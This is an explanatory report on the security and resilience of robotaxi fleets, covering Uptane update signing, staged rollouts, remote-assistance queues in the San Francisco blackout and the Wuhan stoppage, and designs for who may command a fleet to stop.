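### Bridges across the barriers

Any of these barriers can have a way around it that a diagram doesn't show. IT-Online reported that the carmaker Kaspersky audited had a misconfigured firewall, and that behind it the researchers found a second contractor's login to the telematics system. An earlier Unitree robot, the Go1, had a remote-access service that let strangers find robots and watch their cameras without a password. They could also take full control if the owner had kept the default password, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer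 left backdoor in product* (2025).

Maintenance tools are another common way past these barriers, since they are built to reach parts that nobody else can. Tesla had locked a debugging connection on its production cars' telematics units, but Plaskett and Hudson (2025), in *Technical Advisory*, found a way past the lock. They needed physical access to the unit, so the flaw didn't give them access to the whole fleet, but a remote repair tool would be far more dangerous.

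Bridges between back ends, such as a shared login, can undo much of the benefit of dividing a fleet. If 4,000 cars are divided equally among ten separate back ends, a break-in should reach 400 cars. But if intruders find a login that works everywhere in one break-in out of five, the average rises to 0.2 × 4,000 + 0.8 × 400 = 1,120. Increasing the number of back ends to 100 reduces the average to 832, because the shared login accounts for 800 of those cars. Removing the login and keeping ten back ends would reduce it to 400.

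The best way to test the barriers together is to give testers one ordinary staff or contractor account and count how many cars they can reach with it. Testing each barrier separately would miss most connections that bypass the barriers. NHTSA recommends using testers who didn't help develop the product and who have a strong incentive to find flaws. It also recommends that makers keep an inventory of the software in every car, which can show that two supposedly independent systems contain the same component. Practice drills can also reveal shared dependencies. If an operator deliberately switches off one region's login server and cars in another region stop accepting trips, the second region depends on that server too.

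Even good testers won't find every way across a barrier. At a public hacking contest in January 2026, competitors took three days to demonstrate 76 previously unknown flaws in automotive systems that their makers had presumably already tested (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*).

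## Software updates: several signatures and release in stages

Flaws like those 76 need repairs in cars already on the road, and an over-the-air update is the fastest way to deliver them. In 2018, after Consumer Reports found problems with the original Model 3's braking, Tesla shortened the car's stopping distance by sending out new software.

A software update can shorten or lengthen a car's stopping distance. The researchers who got into Subaru's staff portal could give only the commands it offered, such as unlocking a door, but an update can replace the program that controls which commands the car rejects. Updates are also designed to reach the whole fleet.

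### From the build server to the car

Suppose a robotaxi company wants its cars to leave more room for cyclists. An engineer changes some code, and the company's build server combines it with libraries and purchased modules into one installable file, called an image. Staff test the image, sign it and put it on the update server. Each car downloads it, checks the signature and installs it.

An update can be compromised before anyone signs it. A dishonest engineer, or an outsider with an engineer's password, can alter the code, and a library may already be corrupt when it arrives. Haque and colleagues cite a catalogue of 107 ways to attack a software supply chain, linked to 94 real incidents. They also cite an analysis that found 4,669 malicious files in the main public collection of Python packages.

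An intruder on the build server can add code that appears in none of the engineers' files, so nobody who reviews those files will find it. The best-known case is the attack on SolarWinds, an American software company. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *New version of Uptane Standard clarifies protection strategies for vulnerable vehicles* (2021) describes how attackers slipped malware into a SolarWinds update, which led to data breaches at companies, government agencies and universities. SolarWinds had signed the update like any other release, so its signature was genuine.

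Signing updates makes tampering harder but doesn't stop every attack. If an intruder on the update server changes an image, the car will reject it. But the intruder can withhold a new image or offer last year's, which has a publicly known vulnerability. A simple signature check accepts the old image because its signature is still valid. Inside the car, a compromised control unit can send bad files to other units.

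### How Uptane divides the job

Older update systems kept the signing key on the update server so the server could put together the right package for each car. Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos (2018), in *Uptane*, warned that someone who broke into any part of such a system could compromise many vehicles. A maker could instead keep the key offline, on a device the server can't reach, but then it couldn't quickly tailor updates to particular cars or withdraw a single bad update. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems forced carmakers to choose between these two arrangements.

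Uptane, a free design for car updates that dates from 2016, avoids the choice by using two stores, called repositories. The image repository holds every image and a description of each, which people sign with offline keys, and it changes only every few weeks. The director repository is an automated service that selects the image each control unit in each car should install and signs these instructions with online keys. A car can install an image only if it matches both the signed description and the signed instructions.

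In each repository, Uptane's standard divides the signing among four roles:

- *Targets* signs the list of images, with the size of each and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The director's list also says which unit should install which image.
- *Snapshot* signs a record of which lists belong together, so that nobody can combine an old list with a new one.
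- *Timestamp* signs a short-lived statement of what is newest. An intruder who replays last month's statement fails, because it has expired.
- *Root* signs the list of keys that count for all four roles and the number of signatures each role needs. It can also replace a stolen key.

An update then goes through these steps:

1. Each control unit signs a report of the software it is running. One of them, the primary, collects the reports and sends them to the director.
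2. The director compares the reports with its own inventory of that car, picks a set of images that work together, and signs instructions for that car alone.
3. The primary gets the current time from a source it trusts, then checks the director's four kinds of signed file.
4. If there is something new, the primary checks the image repository's files in the same way. The two repositories must agree on each image's name, length and hash. If the maker numbers its releases, the new number can't be lower than the old one.
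5. The primary downloads the images, checks their hashes and passes them on. The other units check again before they install anything.

In the last step, the standard lets units that are too weak to check so many signatures make a partial check, which covers only the director's Targets file. Checking signatures also burdens the server. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) points out that a car with 100 control units gives the director 100 signatures to verify at every check-in. A fleet of 4,000 such cars gives it 400,000.

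### What each stolen key is worth

Uptane's designers assumed that intruders would sometimes get in, and tried to make anything they stole as useless as possible. The table combines information from the Uptane standard and its deployment guide.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The network, but no keys | Block or slow updates, or replay old instructions until they expire |
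| The director's online keys | Order cars to install genuine images that don't work together; load malicious software onto units that make only the partial check, given access to the car's internal network |
| One supplier's key | Sign malicious images for that supplier's parts, which the director still has to select |
| One supplier's key and both repositories | Run malicious software on that supplier's parts |
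| All the signing keys of both repositories | Run malicious software on any unit that takes updates |
| One repository's Root keys | Appoint new signers for that repository |
| The key of an outside time service | Make every signed file look expired, which blocks updates, or make expired files look current |

Of these, the director's keys are the easiest to steal because they have to be online. A thief can't use them to make properly protected units run new code, but could instruct every car to install genuine images that don't work together, which might stop the cars. The fleet also shares a time service, and if that fails, none of the cars may be able to accept a repair.

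If keys are stolen from the director, the holders of the Root keys can replace the stolen keys remotely on units that make the full check. The guide still advises makers to consider updating every car by hand, especially if some units make only the partial check. Theft of the maker's own image-signing keys is far more serious, according to the guide, which recommends updating every car by hand in that case. A carmaker would have to ask millions of owners to visit a dealer, while robotaxis return to a depot anyway.

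Outside experts have also tested the design. *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, by Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, models Uptane mathematically and uses software to search for attacks. They paired eight properties that Uptane should guarantee with nine kinds of attacker, and the search finished for 69 of the 72 pairs. The search found the five flaws that were already known and six new ones, which could keep cars from installing new updates or make them install the wrong ones. The analysis concentrated on units that make the partial check, where Uptane is weakest. The standards body accepted the findings and proposed changes to its documents.

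Uptane does not cover what happens before signing. The standard explicitly excludes attacks on the build system, so an image compromised during the build, as in the SolarWinds attack, would pass every check in the list above. The standard recommends pairing Uptane with other tools, such as in-toto, which records who carried out each build step and lets others verify the record.

### Which carmakers use it

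Uptane's website says that several major carmakers have adopted the design but names none of them, and it calls the industry "legendarily secretive". It does name suppliers, including HERE Technologies and Airbiquity, which have built Uptane into the update systems they sell. Uptane is also part of Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that many carmakers share. The site also mentions a product whose makers removed the Uptane checks to keep things simple.

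Lorch and colleagues list Toyota, Honda, Ford, Nissan, Mercedes and Audi as users of Automotive Grade Linux. This doesn't prove that any of them runs Uptane, since a company can use the operating system with a different updater. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) reports that adoption of Uptane has grown since 2016, and *zk-ScalHard* calls it the current industry standard. Both may be right, but outsiders can't check without knowing which companies use it. UN rules require carmakers to secure their updates but let them choose the design.

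### Requiring several signatures

Uptane can also require several people to sign for the same role. This is called threshold approval, and it means that at least k of n separate key holders must approve an action. The deployment guide suggests requiring signatures from five of eight administrators for the Root role and from three of four keys for the image repository's Targets role.

Take a rule of three out of five, and suppose that a thief has a 1% chance of getting each key, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. With q for the chance of stealing one key, the chance of stealing at least three is

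P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

For q = 0.01 this is 0.00000985, or about 1 in 100,000. If all five keys are on one server and a thief has a 1% chance of breaking into it, the probability is 1% again. The guide says one key is enough for the director's online roles, because an intruder on the server could use all the keys stored there.

As with backup computers, a small shared risk outweighs all the independent ones. If a twentieth of each key's risk comes from a flaw in the brand of security token that every signer carries, the total risk rises to about 51 in 100,000. Splitting the signers among two or three brands of token would probably help more than adding a sixth signer.

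A higher threshold also makes it harder for the operator to sign an urgent repair. The next table shows both risks for five keys, assuming each signer has a 10% chance of being unreachable on a given night.

| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that the operator can't sign tonight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
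| 4 | 1 in 20 million | 8% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |

Requiring three of the five signatures seems sensible with these numbers. If all five were required, the company could not send a repair on two nights in five, and a single lost key would block updates until Root replaced it. If the lost key were a Root key, there may be no way to replace it remotely.

The arithmetic also holds only if the signers check what they sign. If four of them approve whatever the first one sends, a thief needs to deceive only one person. Even careful signers can't spot malicious code that the build server added after the engineers' review. To catch it, two signers can each build the image from the same source code on different machines and compare the hashes. This works only if the build process produces exactly the same file each time, which takes some engineering effort.

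### Releasing to a few cars first

Signatures show who approved an update but not whether it works. Engineers test updates before release, but they can't test everything. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) simulated two driver-assistance functions on seven vehicle models in 22 driving scenarios. The 224 tests took 59 hours. Their method for picking the most revealing tests saved 3.3 hours on average but found only 79% of the tests that would have exposed a failure.

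Owners of private cars add to the problem by declining updates. If there are ten optional updates, a car can have any of 1,024 combinations. Bombarda and colleagues note that BMW sends updates to more than 10 million cars. A robotaxi operator has far fewer combinations to test because it decides what software every car runs.

Staged release catches some of the faults that testing misses. The operator sends the update to a few cars and continues only if they stay healthy. If a defect shows in a given car with probability p per day, the chance that a first group of n cars reveals it within d days is

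P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × d)

The expression in brackets is the probability that one car gets through one day without showing the defect, and the exponent is the number of car-days. If a defect shows in 1 car in 1,000 each day, a first group of 500 cars has a 39% chance of revealing it within a day, and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance of revealing a defect requires about 3/p car-days.

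A first group of 3,000 cars would be three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, too many to limit the harm from a bad update. Running the update on 500 cars for six days also gives 3,000 car-days. This works for defects that occur at random, but it would miss one that appears only after ten days of continuous running, or only in snow if all 500 cars are in Phoenix. The first group should therefore include cars from every city and with every version of the hardware.

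Somebody also has to recognise the problem. If one car in 1,000 already stops each day for other reasons, the operator should expect three stops in 3,000 car-days without a defect. A defect that doubles the rate would raise this to six, but a harmless update would also produce six or more stops about 8% of the time. The operator should compare the first group with similar cars on the old software, and may need to wait longer before updating more cars.

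Staging is most useful against severe faults, which are also the easiest to detect. Testing an update on 40 cars for one day gives a 95% chance of seeing a defect that affects 1 car in 14 per day, and a defect that affects every car would appear almost immediately. An operator could start with 40 cars for a day, expand to 500 for six days, and then send the update to the rest of the fleet.

Staged release is much weaker against a deliberate attack. An intruder can write code that does nothing until a chosen date. Until then p is zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection no matter how large the first group is. An intruder who controls the director could also send the malicious version only to cars outside the first group. The waiting period still gives staff a few days to notice a release that nobody ordered, unless the account that starts a release can also skip the stages.

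### CrowdStrike in 2024 and Jeep in 2025

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world that ran its software. The software expected 21 inputs but received 20, and when it tried to read the missing one, it crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

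CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most machines that had already crashed kept crashing when they restarted, often before they could download the correction. Staff had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the file, one computer at a time. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual Windows installations of CrowdStrike's software were back online.

CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its program. But it treated the faulty file, which described what kinds of attack to look for, as data and sent it to everyone at once. The company now releases such files in stages, lets customers decide when to take them, and has added the missing check on the number of inputs. Releasing the file first to 1 machine in 1,000 would have limited the damage to about 8,500 machines, provided that somebody was watching them. Robotaxi operators have the same kind of files,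 including maps, lists of closed roads and settings, so an operator that releases only its driving software in stages could repeat CrowdStrike's mistake.

In October 2025, Jeep sent its 4xe plug-in hybrids an update that caused some of them to lose drive power. Bombarda and colleagues cite the case as a safety failure. Press reports at the time said that the update was for the telematics software and that some cars lost power while moving. Jeep's owner, Stellantis, withdrew the update and sent out a corrected version. It isn't clear how many cars lost power.

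The Jeep failure was harder to catch than CrowdStrike's because the cars started normally after the update and failed later, on the road. A check that the installation had succeeded would have found nothing wrong. The first cars to get an update therefore have to drive for a while before the others get it.

Both companies could stop sending the bad file quickly, but only Jeep could send the repair by the same route. Control units therefore need to keep a copy of the last working image and return to it if the new one fails, as Uptane's standard recommends. Returning to an earlier image conflicts slightly with protection against old images. If the cars refuse any release with a lower version number, the operator can restore last week's software remotely only by signing it again under a higher number, so the signers have to be reachable that night.

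### The cost of waiting

Releasing an update cautiously leaves cars exposed for longer when the update fixes a security flaw. In 2025, PCA Cyber Security's laboratory in Hungary found a flaw in the Bluetooth software of Volkswagen's ID.4. According to Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat*, the researchers could track the car, record a conversation inside it, and operate the wipers and sunroof. An administrator account without a password helped them get further into the system. Volkswagen took 18 months to start sending the fix to hundreds of thousands of cars.

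Volkswagen told The Times that its customers had never been at risk. An attacker would have had to stay within Bluetooth range and trick someone into accepting a connection, so the delay may have done little harm. But staging can't explain an 18-month delay, since a six-day first stage is only about 1% of it. The release schedule can account for a little more. Ford updates its cars quarterly in the United States, according to Jalopnik's *Automakers Are Changing How They Roll Out Over-The-Air Updates*, and a repair held for the next release would wait six weeks on average.

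An operator can estimate whether a stage is worth the delay. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would stop every car, and a first group of 500 would reveal it. In a fleet of 4,000, updating that group first protects the other 3,500 cars, which prevents 35 stopped cars on average. A six-day stage is then worthwhile if the flaw that the update repairs stops fewer than about six cars a day. If attackers are already using the flaw, the stage should last only hours.

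A single software update can repair a whole fleet without workshop visits. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because they might drive past stopped school buses. It had already updated all of them within weeks, by 17 November, whereas Fiat Chrysler had needed USB sticks and workshop visits after the Jeep hack. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses after the update, so the entire fleet needed another repair.

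## Remote assistance and the cloud link

A Waymo car that can't determine whether it may pass a stopped school bus can request help from a remote assistant, but the assistant may also be wrong. In a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, a car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and drove past a bus with its stop sign out, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

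A wrong answer from a remote assistant usually affects one car, but the whole fleet shares one pool of assistants, so if they fall behind, every car that needs them has to wait. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025. Three months later, more than 100 cars stopped in Wuhan, where the cloud connection may have failed.

### What assistants do, and what a car does meanwhile

Most of the work is routine. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes tasks that range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each request goes to an available agent with the right training, who answers within seconds on average and can then take another request. A separate team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

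Waymo says its software may request help even when it could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before anyone answers. Outsiders can't check how much the cars depend on help, because all seven companies that the senator questioned refused to say how often assistants step in.

Waymo says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Aurora and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, say much the same. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that this assumes the car can reach the roadside without the remote guidance it had requested. A car that requested help because cones were blocking its way might be unable to.

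A slow answer at a dark traffic light affects a car differently from a lost connection. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that a car that has requested confirmation waits until an agent handles the request. The filing gives no time limit after which the car stops waiting and pulls over.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of PG&E's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

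The cars encountered dark traffic signals from about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling cars back to the depot because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return. It resumed service the next day.

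Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the four-way-stop rule seems to have worked. Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet also had 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted at least two minutes and in which a car needed outside help to continue. Waymo says that not all of these stops were related to dark signals and that some may have had other causes, such as congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, that would be fewer than one for every four signals crossed.

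The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote in its summary of a March 2026 hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. This figure almost certainly counts stops, not cars. Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area, and Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, spoke of 1,593 "stoppages", according to The Voice of San Francisco. That averages just under two stops per car.

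Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. This fits the SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals, which is just under 4% of 1,593. Some of those cars were already parked out of the way. It is harder to say how much traffic the others held up, because Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long those cars had blocked the road. Waymo had at first refused to give even the number of stops, calling it a trade secret.

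The SFCTA reports that at least three stopped cars directly hindered emergency services. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that day, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's executives himself. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline, so the city's method for getting stalled cars moved failed for the same reason the cars had stalled.

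Before Waymo gave its own explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that wireless networks might have failed, that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo might have been bad at sorting and assigning a flood of requests. The first explanation has some support, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had knocked out cellular networks. But Waymo blames a backlog of requests, which is closest to the third.

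Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. At the hearing, Waymo's staff said that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that PG&E had been too optimistic about when the power would return. Those are fair reasons to keep going through a half-hour outage, but by the evening every car still in service was adding to the queue.

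### How the queue gets out of hand

Waymo hasn't published enough data to reconstruct the backlog, but a hypothetical example can show how one forms. Twenty assistants who take 30 seconds per request can answer 2,400 requests an hour. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, the assistants are busy 42% of the time, and a manager might reasonably think the team is overstaffed.

Then the lights go out, and each car needs help again two minutes after an assistant last answered it. The cars send 500 requests in the first minute, and the assistants answer 40. After a few minutes, nearly all the cars are waiting for an answer.

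From then on the assistants are always busy, and the fleet can get at most 2,400 answers an hour, which is one every 25 minutes for each of the 1,000 cars. Each car drives for two of those minutes and waits for the other 23, so about 920 cars are standing still at any moment.

With N cars, c assistants, s minutes per answer and Z minutes of driving between requests,

Wait = N s / c − Z

The first term is the time between answers to the same car, and subtracting the driving time leaves the wait. The formula applies once the assistants are always busy, which happens at about 100 cars in this example. Each car beyond that adds 1.5 seconds to every car's wait.

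Several things could shorten the queue, and they differ a lot in how many cars they get moving:

| Change to the example | Wait per request | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 minutes | 920 of 1,000 |
| Twice as many assistants | 10.5 minutes | 840 of 1,000 |
| Half as many cars in service | 10.5 minutes | 420 of 500 |
| Each car needs help every 20 minutes, not every 2 | 5 minutes | 200 of 1,000 |
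| Each car waits at most a minute, then goes on by itself | 1 minute | about 330 of 1,000 |

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should make sure there are backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Extra staff help less than expected, because a car that gets its answer sooner also sends its next request sooner. Clearing the queue of requests by hiring would take 200 assistants, ten times as many as on a normal day.

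Taking cars off the road works better if the operator does it early. Zoox says it monitors its assistants' workload in real time and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. But withdrawn cars must be able to park without help, or they only add to the queue for assistance.

The order in which assistants answer matters too. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a car stuck behind another robotaxi is wasted effort, since the car still can't move. If a third of the answers went to such cars, the wait in the example would rise from 23 minutes to more than 35. Assistants would have to free the car at the front first, which Smith thinks may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

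The real overload was much milder than the one in the example. Waymo's cars had about two long waits each over 11 hours, while a car in the example has more than two an hour.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so that staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there cross dark intersections with fewer requests for confirmation. At the hearing, it added that it was training its hotline dispatchers better and had created a kind of triage for urgent problems. It wouldn't say when it would have more capacity to respond.

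Marking a region is probably the most useful of these changes because it reduces the number of questions, which, judging by the table, helps more than doubling the staff. However, the mark comes from the back end, so a car that has lost its connection can't receive it, and an earthquake may well take down the phone network along with the lights. The mark also makes many cars less cautious at once, so staff who set it by mistake, or an intruder, would affect all of them. A car that has just met three dark signals in a row could infer the outage without the mark.

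### The Wuhan stoppage

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stationary Apollo Go cars at around 9 pm on 31 March 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, police said that more than 100 cars had stopped and that a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system malfunction", but did not elaborate. No injuries were reported.

One passenger in a stopped car saw a message on the screen saying that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that help was on its way, and eventually got out alone. Traffic police rescued another passenger after nearly two hours on an elevated road, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The same article mentions several rear-end collisions, in which drivers couldn't avoid the stopped cars.

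According to the article, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. The article cites no source for this. A week later the South Korean newspaper ETNews, in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), still described the police conclusion as provisional. The lost link is therefore a plausible press account, not an official finding. It would explain why so many cars stopped together, but not why others among the hundreds that Baidu had in the city apparently didn't, although those may have been parked.

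If the account is right, hiring more assistants would not have helped in Wuhan, because no request could have reached them. Every car would have been built to react to a lost link in the same way. That reaction probably looked like a sensible precaution in each car, but it would have made the cloud connection a single point of failure.

ETNews reported in July that Baidu was resuming service in stages, but ifeng wrote that most of the Wuhan cars were still parked under covers.

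### Does a stop in a live lane count as minimal risk?

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE International's standard on driving automation. Smith has argued for four years that the definition should include a minimum level of safety that a stopped car must reach before the term applies. Without one, a company can apply the term to a car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road as well as to one in a parking bay.

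His own test compares the car with a human driver. If the car keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or reaches a true minimal risk condition, he would class it as level 4. If it pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", he thinks the better label is arguably level 3, where the system may call on a human to take over. By this reasoning, a robotaxi that waits in an intersection for a remote answer still partly depends on a human driver.

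The operators can reasonably reply that a car that stops unnecessarily delays other people, but one that crosses when it shouldn't could kill someone. A confused car is also a poor judge of whether it is safe to move. Waymo says its cars wait to avoid going through an intersection inappropriately, and it told the San Francisco supervisors that they have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in the city than human drivers do. That figure is the company's own, but it gives some support to the case for caution.

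This reply works for one car, but the harm from each stop can grow as more robotaxis stop. A second car stopped beside the first, for example, closes a two-lane road. The harm from a wrong crossing stays the same, so cars in a fleet should move more readily as more of them get stuck. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr made a similar point about Wuhan, according to ETNews.

The reply is also weaker on a ring road than at a junction. Even a single car stopped in the middle lane of a fast road is a hazard, because drivers don't expect to find one there as they would at a traffic light that is out.

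Smith's floor has to allow some stops in a lane. A car whose steering has failed should stop where it is, as a human driver would. A workable rule might allow such a stop when something is wrong with the car itself, but not when the car is only waiting for an answer from remote assistance or has no signal. Some cases would still be hard, such as a car that can't find a way past a crash and has no hard shoulder to pull onto.

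### The Chinese standard

China has gone some way towards such a rule. In June 2026 the drafters of a mandatory safety standard for self-driving systems finished the version they submitted for approval. According to ifeng, that version requires a car to work out a reasonable response with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids leaving the problem to remote staff.

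The government issued the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. These dates come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler used language models and warns that it isn't authoritative. TechNode gives the same starting date and confirms that the final text covers remote assistance at levels 3 and 4. According to a summary on Webull, the standard also regulates when and how a car must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

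Much will depend on what testers accept as "reasonable". A maker could claim that stopping in the lane is a reasonable response to a lost link, although few attentive drivers would stop on a ring road because their phone had lost its signal. The standard also requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, which is close to Smith's test.

Shanghai addresses staffing in its rules for test and demonstration cars, in force since 30 October 2026. Companies must send someone to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. They must also have one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special approval, according to the same guide. Even at the lower ratio, the fleet of 1,000 cars in the example would have more than 300 officers, easily enough to prevent the queue. Waymo has one agent for every 43 cars. However, a ratio like Shanghai's is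 expensive, and it doesn't help a car that can't connect to the officers.

### What a car has to decide alone

As a rule of thumb, a decision belongs in the car if an hour without a remote response would leave 1,000 cars standing in the road.

Leaving the traffic lane clearly does, and so does crossing at a dark signal, since the assistants are busiest during a blackout. The car also has to limit how long it waits for an answer. After a minute or so without one, it could treat the link as lost and either go on cautiously or pull over. Aurora says that if no assistant responds, for whatever reason, its trucks already carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

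People near the car shouldn't depend on the back end either. A passenger must be able to open the door, and a firefighter must be able to move the car without phoning anyone first. First responders moved at least two of Waymo's cars by hand during the blackout.

Other decisions can wait for a remote assistant. It does little harm if a parked car waits an hour for its next trip or for permission to return to service. A car can also wait for an assistant before an unusual manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to get around an obstacle, provided it has first got out of everyone's way. Some decisions, including when to suspend the service across a city, are better made centrally because a single car can't see how many others are in trouble.

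A car with these powers will now and then cross an intersection when an assistant would have told it to wait. Cars also need space to park. At 6 metres each, the 829 cars in the blackout would have needed about 5 kilometres of kerb. That isn't much for a third of San Francisco, but it could be a problem if identical software sent them all to the same few streets.

Every car has the same fallback program, which rarely runs, and a blackout may be the first time that hundreds of cars need it at once. An operator can test it on ordinary days by cutting off remote assistance to a few empty cars at a time, with staff nearby, and counting how many reach the kerb.

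## Dividing the power to command and stop the fleet

No single car can detect how many others are stuck, so somebody needs the power to stop the whole fleet. But an intruder could also use the command that clears the streets after an earthquake, and an employee could send it to the wrong city by mistake.

The harm a stop command can do depends partly on what "stop" means. If cars finish their current trips but accept no new ones, they leave the streets gradually and nobody gets stranded. An order to pull over at the next safe place ends thousands of trips early, and an order to brake at once could leave cars stopped in traffic lanes. An operator can treat these as separate commands and give fewer people access to the more dangerous ones.

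### Four ways to hold the stop command

In the simplest arrangement, only the operator can order the fleet to stop. Waymo used this power during the San Francisco blackout. One person can give the order within a minute, but so can an intruder with access to that person's account. If the operator's staff hesitate, nobody else can give it.

An operator can instead use threshold approval, as it might for software updates, and require two of its three duty managers, or one manager and a city official, to approve a command to the fleet. But in an emergency, the second person may be asleep, or unreachable because the phone network that the cars also use has failed.

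Consumer Watchdog proposed a switch, costing 50 cents or less, that would give whoever is in a car the power to disconnect it from the internet. Nobody could use the switch to stop a fleet. The group thought it would be most valuable after an attack. American air traffic stopped for several days after 11 September 2001 while officials made sure it was safe to fly. Checking hundreds of millions of permanently connected cars could take months, the group argued, but drivers with a switch could disconnect their cars and start driving again.

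This assumes that the car's software is not already compromised when the car is disconnected. The same report describes "sleeper" malware that attackers install in advance and that activates at a set time. Disconnecting the car would leave such malware in place and also block an over-the-air repair. In addition, the proposal was for cars with human drivers. An empty robotaxi has nobody to press the switch, and if a passenger pressed it, the robotaxi would probably pull over because it had lost its connection. The switch could still help a passenger or a firefighter disconnect one car from a compromised fleet.

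The fourth design lets public services declare an emergency zone. A fire department marks an area on a map for a limited time, and every operator's cars leave it or stay out. The people who know about the fire can give the order without first having to reach the operator's hotline. In San Francisco, a zone might have kept more robotaxis away from the two fires, but it couldn't have moved cars that were already waiting for a remote assistant. Someone who stole a fire department's account could close a bridge, or crowd the cars into one street by closing all the others. The cars could limit the damage by rejecting zones that are too large or have no expiry time.

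| Who holds the power | An intruder captures the holder | The holder is mistaken | The holder is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator alone | Every car stops | Every car stops | Nobody can stop the fleet |
| Several approvers | One stolen account does nothing; enough of them stop every car | The others can refuse | The stop comes late or not at all |
| Whoever is in the car | One car loses its link | One car loses its link | The car stays connected |
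| Public services, by zone | Cars avoid or leave an area until the zone expires | Cars avoid or leave an area for no reason | Cars drive into the emergency |

An operator can combine these designs. For example, one manager might be able to stop new trips in a city, while pulling over the whole fleet would require two managers. Restarting should probably take more approvals than stopping, because a parked car can wait an hour, and an intruder may want infected cars back on the road.

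The car can also block a fleet-wide command. Eslami and Yu would treat guidance sent to the whole fleet as only one input to a car's planning, so an order to brake to a halt on a motorway could still fail the car's fixed safety check.

### What another approval costs

Suppose an operator alerts five managers, and each takes 10 minutes on average to answer, at random and independently of the others. With five people still to answer, the first reply takes 10/5 = 2 minutes on average. Four people are then left, so the next reply takes another 10/4 = 2.5 minutes. For k approvals from n people who each take m minutes on average,

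Wait = m × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)]

With five approvers, getting one approval takes 2 minutes, getting two takes 4.5, getting three takes nearly 8, and getting all five takes almost 23. The last approvals add the most time because they come from the slowest people.

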